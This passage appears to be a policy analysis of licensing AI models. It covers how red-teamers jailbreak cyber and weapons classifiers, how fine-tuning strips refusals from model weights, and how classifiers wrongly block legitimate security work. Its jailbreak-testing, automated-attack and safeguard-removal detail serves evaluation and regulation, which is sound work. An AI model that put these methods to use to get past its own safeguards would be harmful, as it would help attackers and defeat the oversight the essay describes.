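Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model's September successor, describes a simpler rule. Any user may ask Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write. The classifiers still block such searches in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that software companies ship, because an attacker is more likely than a defender to have only the binary. A classifier can easily tell source code from binaries, but the rule is rough because attackers can download open-source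 code as easily as defenders can.

In June, the Amazon researchers mostly got Fable 5 to find flaws in source code, and the government treated this as a dangerous failure. Since September, a more capable model has done the same for anyone who asks. Whether an answer counts as a jailbreak depends on the provider's policy, so a provider could improve its test results by forbidding less. There may be good reasons to forbid less, but the regulator should make that decision and write its own list of forbidden tasks.

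### Running the test

A forbidden task, such as breaking into a particular test server and copying a marked file, should be concrete enough that nobody can dispute the result. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose tasks that two older models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, could usually complete. If testers then failed to get Fable 5 to complete a task, the likely reason was its safeguards rather than a lack of ability. This control is sensible, but it leaves out tasks that only the newest model can do, which are the ones a license is meant to prevent. A regulator could include those tasks by first confirming that the same model can complete them without safeguards.

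Some test tasks should be long, because a real attack takes many steps and a safeguard may trigger only late. Anthropic had Fable 5, with its cyber safeguards on, make 410 attempts to write exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine. The safeguards flagged 407 of them, but on average only after 27 turns. Nobody was trying to fool the safeguards. An inspector would want to examine the three unflagged attempts, and what the model had produced in the others before the safeguards flagged them.

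The next decision is how much access to give testers. In the bug bounty for Fable 5, participants had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Real attackers can do both. By contrast, OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased versions of its biological safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, internal policy documents, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off individual safeguards so testers could probe the others separately.

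Giving testers deep access is the quickest way to find weaknesses, but it reveals less about the time and resources an outsider would need. It would be sensible to require two tests, one by a team that gets everything it asks for and one by a team using ordinary accounts, with the provider's monitoring and account bans active. For both, the regulator should set the number of people, their skills, the days and the computing power beforehand, because a finding of no jailbreaks means little without those details.

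Testers should begin with known attacks. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against GPT-6 Astra to check that old weaknesses had not returned. A failure would be embarrassing, but a pass is weak evidence because the provider has usually trained its safeguards on these attacks. Anthropic's 99% figure has the same weakness. New attacks are more informative, particularly from people who can watch how the safeguards react and adjust their attacks. Software can do some of this searching. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card, the company spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, which would take a single chip about 80 years. Few regulators could afford that, so they will have to rely on the provider's search and use their experts to check what it missed.

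Testers then have to judge whether an answer would help an attacker, because a jailbroken model can write pages of alarming text that are wrong or too vague to use. In the first version of Anthropic's method, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a language model grades each answer against a list of topics a full answer would cover, and considers its technical depth and whether it offers concrete steps. In the January study, an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as an answer from a model without safeguards.

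Half is a convenient threshold, but some parts of an answer matter more than others. The one difficult step may be all an attacker needs, and the rest may be worthless without it. The grader also compares the answer with what an unguarded model wrote, which may itself be wrong. Hacking is easier to judge than weapons chemistry because testers can run the exploit in a sealed environment. Anthropic's newer cyber tests do this and automatically check whether the attack reached its goal.

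Jailbreaks can also make a model less competent. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions wrapped in two jailbreaks that had worked on older classifiers. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. Attackers will keep the jailbreaks that reduce performance least, so the difference between the two matters more than the average.

Finally, the testers should send the same system a large sample of legitimate requests and count how many it blocks. The sample should come from people whose work resembles an attack, such as penetration testers, malware analysts and the maintainers of security software. Most requests in a random sample of all traffic have nothing to do with hacking, so almost any classifier would appear to block few legitimate requests.

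### What testers found

The most encouraging result comes from the January 2026 study. Participants in a bug bounty, with prizes of up to $35,000, spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to get past the classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5. They sought detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No jailbreak drew out answers to all eight with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. One, which took 30 hours to find, drew out answers to more than five.

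Whether the jailbreak that got six of the eight answers was universal depends on the definition. The study's headline result counts a jailbreak as universal only if it gets all eight. But an early footnote, citing the 2025 paper, defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions in a field, and by that definition the testers found one. A regulator should set the required number of answers before the test begins, or the provider and its critics will each choose the definition that suits them.

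Another footnote shows that bug bounties can miss universal jailbreaks. Participants had also failed to find one for the version just before the final one, after some 569,000 attempts. Experts working outside the bounty then found several, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The study reports no similar expert attack on the final version.

The tests above concerned questions about weapons, where a few good answers may be enough to enable harm. In April 2026, UK AISI attacked the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak within six hours, according to CNAS. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking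 whether the final version was effective.

Fable 5 did better, but participants in the public bug bounty were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. They made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours, and found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single, fairly simple task. A private competition on Fable 5 itself had received only 2,000 submissions, none successful. Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could make up to 400 calls and go back after being blocked. It completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5.

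Paid specialists, mostly testing the same kind of modified Opus 4.8, had mixed results. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task and made no progress. Trajectory Labs found a way to make the model exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, but it took five days just to adapt that method from an earlier version of the safeguards to the final one.

UK AISI made the most progress against Fable 5's final safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions on topics such as finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to finish a long one. The institute was still improving the jailbreak when Fable 5 came out.

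On June 30 Anthropic nevertheless wrote that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The two statements are compatible under the system card's definition of "universal", which requires a jailbreak to unlock most or all cyber tasks. The test tasks mostly involved taking actions rather than answering questions, and UK AISI's jailbreak wasn't reliable enough for that. The jailbreak for single questions comes close to meeting a looser definition, which requires only that it unlock a whole class of dangerous answers. Anthropic also claimed that all the jailbreaks reported so far were minor and reached little beyond the safety margin, which is harder to reconcile with the institute's mention of several "malicious" steps. Anthropic doesn't say in the June 30 post how the institute's work ended.

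UK AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, according to the security firm Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card. It found them in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks and did not seem to make the model less capable, so the loss of competence in the January study is not a reliable protection. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks it knew of, but UK AISI expected to find more like them.

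| System | Testers | Effort | Best result for the attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, weapons questions | Bug bounty | 1,736 hours | One jailbreak that answered six or seven of eight questions |
| GPT-5.5, cyber | UK AISI | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak, including long tasks |
| Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's | Public bug bounty | About 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for one task each |
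| Fable 5, cyber | UK AISI | A few hours, then about two days | Single answers, then parts of long tasks |
| GPT-5.6, cyber | UK AISI | Hours, for some | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
| Fable 5.1, cyber | Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours | Four exploits, each with a weaker model's help |

The hours in this table are not a reliable way to rank the models. UK AISI warns against comparing its time on Fable 5 with its work on other systems, because the testing window was short and the team first had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

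The last row shows how hard it can be to tell what a safeguard has prevented. Trajectory Labs sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests and never got a complete working exploit from that model alone. In four sessions, however, the testers got one by combining its answers with the work of a less capable model. Anthropic expects that the weaker model could have done about as well unaided. A regulator should insist on checking this by giving the weaker model the same tasks alone, which is easy to do. In two other tests of Fable 5.1, 10a Labs got nothing it could turn into a weapon from 6,700 prompts, and an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan got useful answers to two of 200 questions, neither from the more harmful half.

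Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This claim is narrower than the one in June because such a jailbreak must be easy to find and use, as well as universal. A jailbreak that took an expert team three weeks to find would probably not qualify, but an intelligence service could still use it.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6, including on longer tasks. Its main published figure, a 91.5% refusal rate, comes from a fixed set of tests, so a regulator can't tell from it whether UK AISI's experts would now need six hours or six weeks to jailbreak the model.

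Models do seem to be getting harder to jailbreak over the longer run. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the head of UK AISI's red team, reported that the time to find a universal jailbreak had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models in six months, though his team had still broken every system it tried. He found that a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks. A regulator therefore can't assume that a more capable successor will be safer, and has to test it too.

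### What the numbers can support

Safeguards give limited protection even when attacks succeed far less often than the 8.5% in the GPT-6 Astra example. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). With 500 attempts, the chance is over 99%.

The calculation can also run the other way. Suppose testers make *n* independent attempts and none succeeds. The highest success rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence, solves

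*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n*

For the 198,000 attempts in the January study, the limit is about 0.0015%, or one success in 66,000 attempts, counting only jailbreaks that answer all eight questions. An attacker who made another 198,000 attempts at that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding, so testing can't rule out much about attackers who make more attempts than the testers did.

A bigger problem is that attempts are not independent. People learn from each failure, so an attacker's thousandth attempt is much better than the first. The jailbreak that got answers to more than five questions took 30 hours of work, and extrapolating from the success rate of a random prompt would not have predicted it. Many of the 198,000 attempts were probably small variations on the same idea, and if the idea is bad, a thousand variations are little more likely to succeed than one. The 0.0015%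 limit therefore doesn't apply to an attacker who adapts.

Counting teams instead of attempts gives a more realistic estimate. If 50 separate teams try for a week and all fail, then by the same formula up to 6% of similar teams could still succeed. If 20 equally skilled hostile teams attacked the model, the chance that at least one got through could be as high as 70%. Even this estimate assumes that the hostile teams resemble the testers, which is a poor assumption about an intelligence service.

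Comparisons between safeguards are uncertain too. In the January study, testers found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts on the oldest system and one in 198,000 on the newest, so the rate fell by almost three-quarters. But if the newest system were no better than the oldest, testers would still have found at most one in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. The newest system is probably better, but these two rates aren't enough to prove it.

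The same arithmetic applies to the draft license. To show with 95% confidence that the provider catches at least 90% of staged attacks, testers must run 29 independent attacks and the provider must catch them all. The 99.9% standard for mass-casualty weapons requires about 3,000, again with no misses. Nobody can devise 3,000 truly different attacks every three months, so in practice testers would use many variations of a smaller number. The regulator should say so openly, or drop the percentage and require that several expert teams fail to get past the safeguards within a stated time.

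No amount of testing can prove that no jailbreak exists. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 words, and testers try a few hundred thousand. Most of those sequences are nonsense, but some jailbreaks look like nonsense too. More fundamentally, CNAS argues that a model learns the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests from examples and will get it wrong somewhere. New methods of attack also appear. In February 2026, a month after the classifier study, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Trajectory Labs later spent about five days trying it on safeguards like those of Fable 5. It found no universal jailbreak but got some answers to single questions.

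Passing a test can support a claim about the minimum time, skill and money a successful attack would take. A certificate might read: "Three teams of four experienced testers, with full API access and $100,000 of computing each, attacked this version for ten days, and none completed more than one of the 20 forbidden tasks." Anthropic made a similar statement when it wrote that it expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The UK AISI result is roughly consistent with that expectation, at least for long tasks.

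A regulator can compare the cost of finding a jailbreak with what an attacker would gain from it. If an expert costs $2,000 a day, a jailbreak that takes four experts ten days costs $80,000. That would deter most petty criminals, who have cheaper tools, but not an intelligence service or a ransomware gang that hopes to collect millions. Once somebody publishes the jailbreak, other attackers can use it without paying to find it.

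### The cost of false positives

The January classifiers flagged 0.05% of requests, against 0.38% for the version in the 2025 paper. Part of that gap comes from changes other than the design, since the researchers' rebuild of the older design refused only 0.073%. A programmer who works with a model all day might send it 200 requests. At 0.05%, that programmer would be blocked once every ten working days on average and would have an 86% chance of at least one block in a month of 20 working days.

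The draft license allows the provider to wrongly block at most 1% of legitimate users. If that means 1% per month, and every user worked like this programmer, the classifier could make only one mistake in about 400,000 requests. This is far stricter than the condition looks, so the license needs to specify a time period. It might also need to define a block, since Fable 5's usual fallback to Opus 4.8 is a much smaller nuisance than no answer.

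The choice of test matters just as much. In Anthropic's general test of harmless but sensitive requests, Fable 5 refused 0.01% through the API, but its classifiers were triggered in up to 5% of real sessions. These figures measure different things because the general test covered 16 policy areas, not just those where the new classifiers are strict, and may not have counted a request as refused if Opus 4.8 answered it. A provider could truthfully report the first figure to a regulator while its customers complained about the second.

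A comparison with a ban should include the cost of false positives. Suppose a million foreign programmers each face two wrongful blocks a month and lose five minutes to each. At $60 an hour, the blocks would cost $10 million a month, or $120 million a year. The earlier example valued foreign access at $300 million a year, so they would cancel two-fifths of that benefit. The burden would also be uneven, since most programmers would rarely notice the classifiers, while a malware analyst might find the model useless and switch to an open one.

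Providers can often reduce false positives after a launch, when they have seen real requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the company adjusted its biology classifiers to block far fewer harmless requests than they did at first. Fable 5.1 also blocks much less defensive security work than Fable 5 did, partly because its rules permit more, although Anthropic gave it a wide safety margin because it is better at hacking. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports both safer handling of harmful requests and fewer refusals of harmless ones. After any such adjustment, the regulator should repeat the attack tests as well as the count of false positives, since loosening the threshold can reduce false positives as much as improving the classifier.

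### Who should run the tests

A provider knows its system best, can test it every day, has the computing power for searches like OpenAI's, and can fix flaws within hours of finding them. But it also chooses the tasks, defines success and decides which results to publish. Anthropic deserves credit for listing the weaknesses of its own bug bounty and for publishing UK AISI's findings on launch day, but a license can't depend on every provider being so frank.

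Bug bounties bring in many people with different ideas, and the provider pays mainly for results, but they are weaker evidence of what the best attackers can do. A $35,000 prize may not interest someone who could sell a jailbreak for more, and participants often lack the tools a serious attacker would have. An hour of bounty testing is clearly less informative than an hour of testing by an expert team. The public bounty on safeguards like Fable 5's ran for about 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, while UK AISI needed only a few hours to get answers to single questions.

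Specialist firms such as Trajectory Labs have the skills to run these tests, but the provider selects and pays them. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic also reviewed the 11 breaks that Trajectory Labs reported and decided how serious they were. Its explanations are plausible, but under a license the regulator should hire the firm and decide how serious any breaks are.

UK AISI has the best public record of breaking safeguards, and it depends on the providers for access but not for money. The outside results that Anthropic published on Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards came from private firms, and eWeek had reported that the company kept its latest model from British testing before the release. CAISI may know as much about Fable 5's safeguards as UK AISI does, but the public has only the brief verdict that Anthropic relayed. Outsiders can learn more from UK AISI's few paragraphs of interim findings because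 they state what the testers achieved and how long it took.

It would also be unwise to let one agency write the standard and decide alone who has met it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes this objection to Executive Order 14409, under which the director of the National Security Agency does both for the hacking abilities of new models. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do the assessments because they don't rely on money from developers, while the government keeps the final decision. The proposal concerns what models can do, but it would suit safeguards equally well. Adding an assessor takes time, which matters when a provider wants to launch, though these centers already have secure facilities and suitable staff.

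The testers also have to check the final, repaired version, which UK AISI could not do for GPT-5.5. A license should require the provider to give testers the repaired system and enough time to attack it again before launch. Testers should try new variations as well as the original jailbreak, because a repair that stops only the original would pass a retest limited to that jailbreak and fail soon afterwards.

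## Controlling fine-tuning and copies of the weights

Tests like these assume that foreign customers can only send requests to the version the testers attacked, but many customers want more access than that. A bank may want to train a model on its own documents, and a government may want one that runs inside its borders. Some developers also publish their weights for anyone to copy. A report by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, treats openness as a spectrum. A license should also distinguish between levels of openness, because different safeguards survive at each level.

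| Level of access | What leaves the provider's control | Safeguards that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | Nothing but the answers | All |
| Fine-tuning on the provider's servers | Part of the training data | Customer checks, classifiers and monitoring. Refusals may weaken. |
| Hosting in a foreign data center | The building and perhaps the machines | All, as long as nobody copies the weights or alters the software |
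| Transfer of the weights to a customer | The model and everything around it | The customer check before delivery, refusals until the customer removes them, and gaps in the model's knowledge |
| Public release | The same, for anyone in the world | Refusals until a user removes them, and gaps in the model's knowledge |

A license for prompting alone is enforceable, because the provider runs every safeguard itself and the regulator doesn't need the customer's cooperation.

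### Why harmless training data can undo refusals

Suppose an airline in Madrid fine-tunes a hosted model on 20,000 of its customer-service emails. For each email, the training adjusts the weights slightly to make the model more likely to write the reply that the airline's staff wrote. The emails are harmless, but they include no examples of the model refusing to help with a cyberattack. If an adjustment improves the replies but also weakens the refusals, nothing in the training corrects it.

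Refusals are easy to lose because refusal training leaves the dangerous abilities in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, cites the argument that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. Further training can weaken refusals even when no one intends it to.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on open-weight models. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for fuller and more convincing compliance. Meta's small Llama-3-8B-Instruct model scored 0.35 on average after fine-tuning on harmless data, compared with 0.85 after deliberate attacks. Harmless training is therefore much less damaging than malicious training, but it is far from safe. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that training on ordinary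 Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

A separate classifier can keep working after the airline fine-tunes the model because the training doesn't change the classifier's own weights. It still inspects requests and answers, whether or not the model would have refused. However, fine-tuning can change the activations that Anthropic's probe and similar classifiers read, so the provider should recheck those classifiers on every new version of the model.

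The system as a whole still gets weaker. In the earlier example, between 0.1% and 1% of attacks got past both the refusals and the classifier. If fine-tuning removes the refusals completely, the full 1% that the classifier misses get through, up to ten times as many as before.

### Checks on hosted fine-tuning

Vetting customers before they can fine-tune a model can screen out people with a suspicious identity or purpose, but it doesn't address well-meaning customers, such as an airline, whose fine-tuning may unintentionally weaken the model's refusals.

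Screening the training data catches openly harmful examples, such as working exploits in a file that should contain customer emails. It misses harmless data that make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues also cite research showing that attackers can train harmful behavior into hosted models with data that pass the provider's screening.

The provider therefore has to test the altered model too. The draft license requires each new version to pass the same tests as the original, which could be expensive. Suppose 500 foreign customers each make two versions a month. Running 29 staged attacks on each of the 1,000 versions means 29,000 attacks, which software could run. But a test by three teams of four experts for ten days, at $2,000 per expert per day, would cost $240,000 per version, or $240 million a month. A regulator would have to accept automated tests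 for most versions and use experts only for a random sample and for versions whose refusals had dropped sharply. Even then, testers can miss harmful behavior that none of their requests triggers.

The tests should measure the altered model's ability as well as its refusals. When Hossain and colleagues made Qwen3-8B as compliant as possible, without limiting the side effects, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. A model this impaired may comply with every request but be of little use to an attacker.

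Hosted providers can also protect a model's refusals during fine-tuning, for example by adding good refusals to the customer's data, or repair them afterwards. Hossain and colleagues point out that these methods require central control over fine-tuning, which nobody has once the weights are public. Their experiments focused on defenses that developers build in before fine-tuning, so a regulator would need separate evidence about how well the hosted providers' methods work.

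The classifiers should stay on the provider's side, with settings the customer can't change. They will miss the same attacks as before, and the fine-tuned model may no longer refuse the requests they miss. A model like Mythos 5, whose cyber safeguards are already off, would have little protection left after fine-tuning except the vetting and whatever monitoring the provider does.

The provider also needs to keep the altered weights on its own servers, where the customer can't download them, so that it can withdraw a dangerous version at once. The customer would still have any answers it had already received, and it could use its training data to fine-tune an open model.

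A license for hosted fine-tuning is enforceable under these conditions. The regulator should rely mainly on the classifiers and the power to withdraw a model version, because the other checks can miss a customer who has accidentally weakened the model's refusals.

### Running the model in a foreign data center

Some customers want the model to run in their own country, perhaps because local law requires their data to stay there. The provider can do this by renting space in a foreign data center and running the model and its classifiers there. But the weights are then outside the provider's country, and people the provider doesn't employ have physical access to the machines. The draft license doesn't allow foreign hosting, so it would need a separate approval with its own conditions.

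Someone at the data center could copy the weights, or try to run the model without its classifiers. Confidential computing, a feature of some modern chips, helps against both. The provider sends the weights in encrypted form, and the chip decrypts them only inside a protected area that the machine's owner can't normally read. Before sending the decryption key, the provider checks the machine from a distance, a process called remote attestation:

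1. When the machine starts, the chip computes a digital fingerprint of the software it is loading, including the classifiers.
2. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
3. A server in the provider's own country checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions.
4. If both are correct, the server sends a decryption key, and the approved software deletes it after a fixed time, such as 24 hours.

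If someone removes the classifiers, the fingerprint changes and the machine gets no key. The provider can end foreign access by no longer renewing the keys. A regulator could verify much of this remotely by keeping its own copy of the approved list and checking the server's records to confirm that only tested versions received keys.

Attestation is weakest against someone with physical access to the machine. Security researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected chips, and a government that controlled the building could let its experts work on the hardware for months. The provider can make this harder by sealing the machines in an enclosure that erases the keys when someone opens it. Inspectors can check the seals, review camera recordings and count the machines and storage drives. Foreign hosting is more like a nuclear plant than ordinary cloud access is, because there is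 a site to visit. But counting the hardware doesn't show whether someone has copied the weights, because copying leaves the original in place.

Limits on the network connection can slow a theft. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the machines can send out only one megabyte per second, which is enough to send 2,500 users 400 characters a second each. Copying the weights would take almost 12 days even if the thief used the whole connection and cut off every customer, which the provider would probably notice. The limit would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, which is one reason to keep them encrypted whenever they are outside the chip.

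A regulator still has to trust that the chipmaker kept its signing keys secret and designed the chip without a serious flaw, and that the provider's own administrators won't approve a bad version of the software. It also has to trust the host government to let inspectors in and not seize the machines. Attestation shows that approved software started, but not whether that software has flaws or who is sending the requests.

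A license for foreign hosting is therefore enforceable in a friendly country that accepts inspections, although with less certainty than a license for domestic hosting. It isn't enforceable in a country whose intelligence services are the main concern, because they could control the building, the staff and the inspectors' visas.

### Safeguards inside the weights

Once a customer holds the weights, any technical protection has to be in the weights themselves. Refusals provide very little protection. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 models in nine ways and tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack. They could push every model above 0.74 on their scale of harmful compliance while it kept at least 90% of its score on a knowledge test. The models had at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), but in preliminary tests two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion,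 were about as easy to alter.

Five of the 21 models had extra defenses against tampering. One defense, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12 but cut the model's score on the knowledge test from about 45% to 18% before anyone had attacked it. A regulator should be wary of developers' own figures for such defenses. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found papers often report resistance to thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while outside teams defeat the best defenses within several hundred steps.

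Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the beginning may work better. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Before training, they removed documents that might teach the model about biological threats, using a list of key terms and, in one version, a classifier that reviewed some of the documents the list had caught. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training and did not noticeably reduce the models' general abilities.

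The researchers then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after initial training. Training on Wikipedia text had undone circuit breaking, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

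However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information it receives, for example through a web search. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defenses held when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. The models were also much weaker than leading ones, and the tests used relatively harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

Researchers have since tried finer filters and other kinds of model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used the same stand-in. It filtered out medical documents and then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, used some of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text. *The Effectiveness and Durability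 of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes UK AISI researchers, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that process protein sequences.

| Study | Largest model | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens | More than ten times the resistance of safeguards added after training |
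| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Fine-tuning until the model matched an unfiltered one | 13 times as many tokens as it took to reverse "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Fine-tuning until the model matched an unfiltered one | Recovery for about $80 of computing |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Fine-tuning until the model matched an unfiltered one | 2.09 million tokens, against 0.10 million with filtering alone |

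The increases in attack length are more reassuring as multiples than as absolute amounts. Glarou and Jaggi made the attack 20 times as long, but the longer attack still took only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of what their model had trained on. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that even the 10,000-step attack from *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing today.

Some trends with model size are encouraging. The advantage of Glarou and Jaggi's method over plain filtering grew from 3 times in their smallest model to 20 times in their largest, and the protein models became harder to restore as they grew. But all of these models are far smaller than the ones a license would cover, and nobody has shown that the trends continue at that size.

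An attacker also needs suitable training text, which may cost much more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the dataset used in their attacks came from a project that cost over $200,000, and suggest collecting good data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. This expense is in the same range as the earlier $80,000 jailbreak, so it would deter roughly the same attackers. But the consequences are worse, because nobody can repair an altered copy of the weights once someone has posted it for download.

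None of the four filtering studies tested hacking ability, which was the government's concern in June. Filtering works best on specialized knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. Hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, so a filter strict enough to prevent it would probably also damage the coding ability that customers pay for.

### Handing the weights to a customer

Without a reliable safeguard in the weights, a license to transfer them depends mostly on the customer keeping to its terms. An inspector can visit the customer and confirm that the running copy matches the approved fingerprint, but can't rule out a second copy. The provider could mark each customer's copy differently so that it could trace a leaked copy to its source, although further training might erase the marks.

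The regulator can still punish a customer that has something to lose, such as a large bank with a branch in New York. This may be enough for a model whose misuse would do limited damage. But punishment comes only after a violation, so a regulator that can't tolerate even one failure should refuse the transfer.

A developer can also reduce the danger by delivering a less capable model. Maiwald and colleagues describe methods that concentrate dangerous knowledge in a small part of the weights, which the developer can cut out before delivery. One training run produces both a full model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. For hosted models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest leaving the knowledge out of the weights and letting only trusted users search a database that contains it. If the provider kept that database in its own country, a thief at a foreign data center would get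 only the filtered model.

### Acting before publication

A developer that releases a model's weights publicly loses even the contract it would have with a known customer. It can attach terms of use, but an anonymous downloader who plans an attack has little reason to follow them. Because release is irreversible, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) recommends that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they have dealt with the risks. The developer cannot enforce a conditional license on published weights, so every condition has to be met before release.

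Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The most obvious one is the decision to publish the weights. A regulator could give testers the weights and a fixed budget, say $1 million for computing and data, and ask them to remove the safeguards. The regulator would then compare the altered model with the best open model. If the altered model gave attackers little extra help, the regulator could allow publication. If it gave them a lot, the developer could offer hosted access instead until open models caught up.

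Opinions differ on whether the government should have this power. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that they should face the same risk reviews as closed models, and that the government should be able to bar those that fail. By contrast, the White House plan will reportedly exempt lower-cost open models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights count as speech but wants any licensing scheme to include First Amendment protections regardless.

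An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check their users' identities, which would destroy open access without reducing foreign risks much. This is a good objection to a rule that lets developers publish weights for Americans only, since foreigners can get any file that anyone can download. It is a weaker objection to a single decision, made before release, on whether to publish the weights to everyone or not at all. Another Just Security article argues that controls on open models could also push foreign users towards Chinese models, which is a reason to block only the few models that would add serious danger.

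American rules on publication also don't bind a Chinese developer. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, and *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) places the model within one generation of American frontier models. UK AISI and CAISI had tested it before the release but had no authority to stop it.

For such models, a government has to act elsewhere in the supply chain. It can restrict the chips that foreign developers need for training, try to prevent distillation from American models, or regulate the companies that run open models for paying customers. Many users will prefer to pay such a company because large models are inconvenient to run at home. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model nearly fills the memory of a server with eight high-end chips. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls that miss their aims, but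 argues that firms providing access to models are often best positioned to act against misuse.

A hosting company can put classifiers around an open model just as the developer of a closed model can. A government could require this of every host in its jurisdiction and test the classifiers in the same way. Attackers could still rent a server and install the model themselves, or find a host in another country. The rule would therefore make misuse less convenient without denying anyone the model.

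## Verifying users and tracing access through intermediaries

Many conditions in the draft license depend on who the customer is. The provider must verify the customer's identity, ownership and purpose before loosening a safeguard, and must be able to suspend foreign accounts without suspending domestic ones. Yet people can open an account with little more than an email address, an internet address and a registration form, as the R Street Institute notes, and none of these is good evidence of who they are.

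### Location, nationality, ownership and intent

An official who wants to keep "Chinese users" away from a model could mean people in China, people with Chinese passports, companies with Chinese owners, or people working for the Chinese state. These groups only partly overlap. A Chinese graduate student debugging her thesis code in Toronto has the passport but fits none of the other descriptions. An American in Ohio who sells logins to a front company is far more dangerous, yet he would pass any check of location, nationality or ownership.

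The June order was based on nationality, which Anthropic could not verify, whereas the company's own restriction on China is based on location and ownership. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company offers no commercial access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere.

| Question | Usual evidence | How it can mislead | Cost to honest users |
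|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the user? | Internet address, payment card, phone number | The user's traffic passes through another country | Wrongful blocks for travelers |
| What nationality does the user hold? | Passport and a live photo | The passport holder lets someone else use the account | Loss of privacy, and exclusion of people without papers |
| Who owns or controls the customer? | Company registers and declarations | A shell company hides the real owner | Days of paperwork |
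| What does the user intend? | Stated purpose, written permission, behavior over time | People lie, and their early requests may be harmless | Continuous monitoring |

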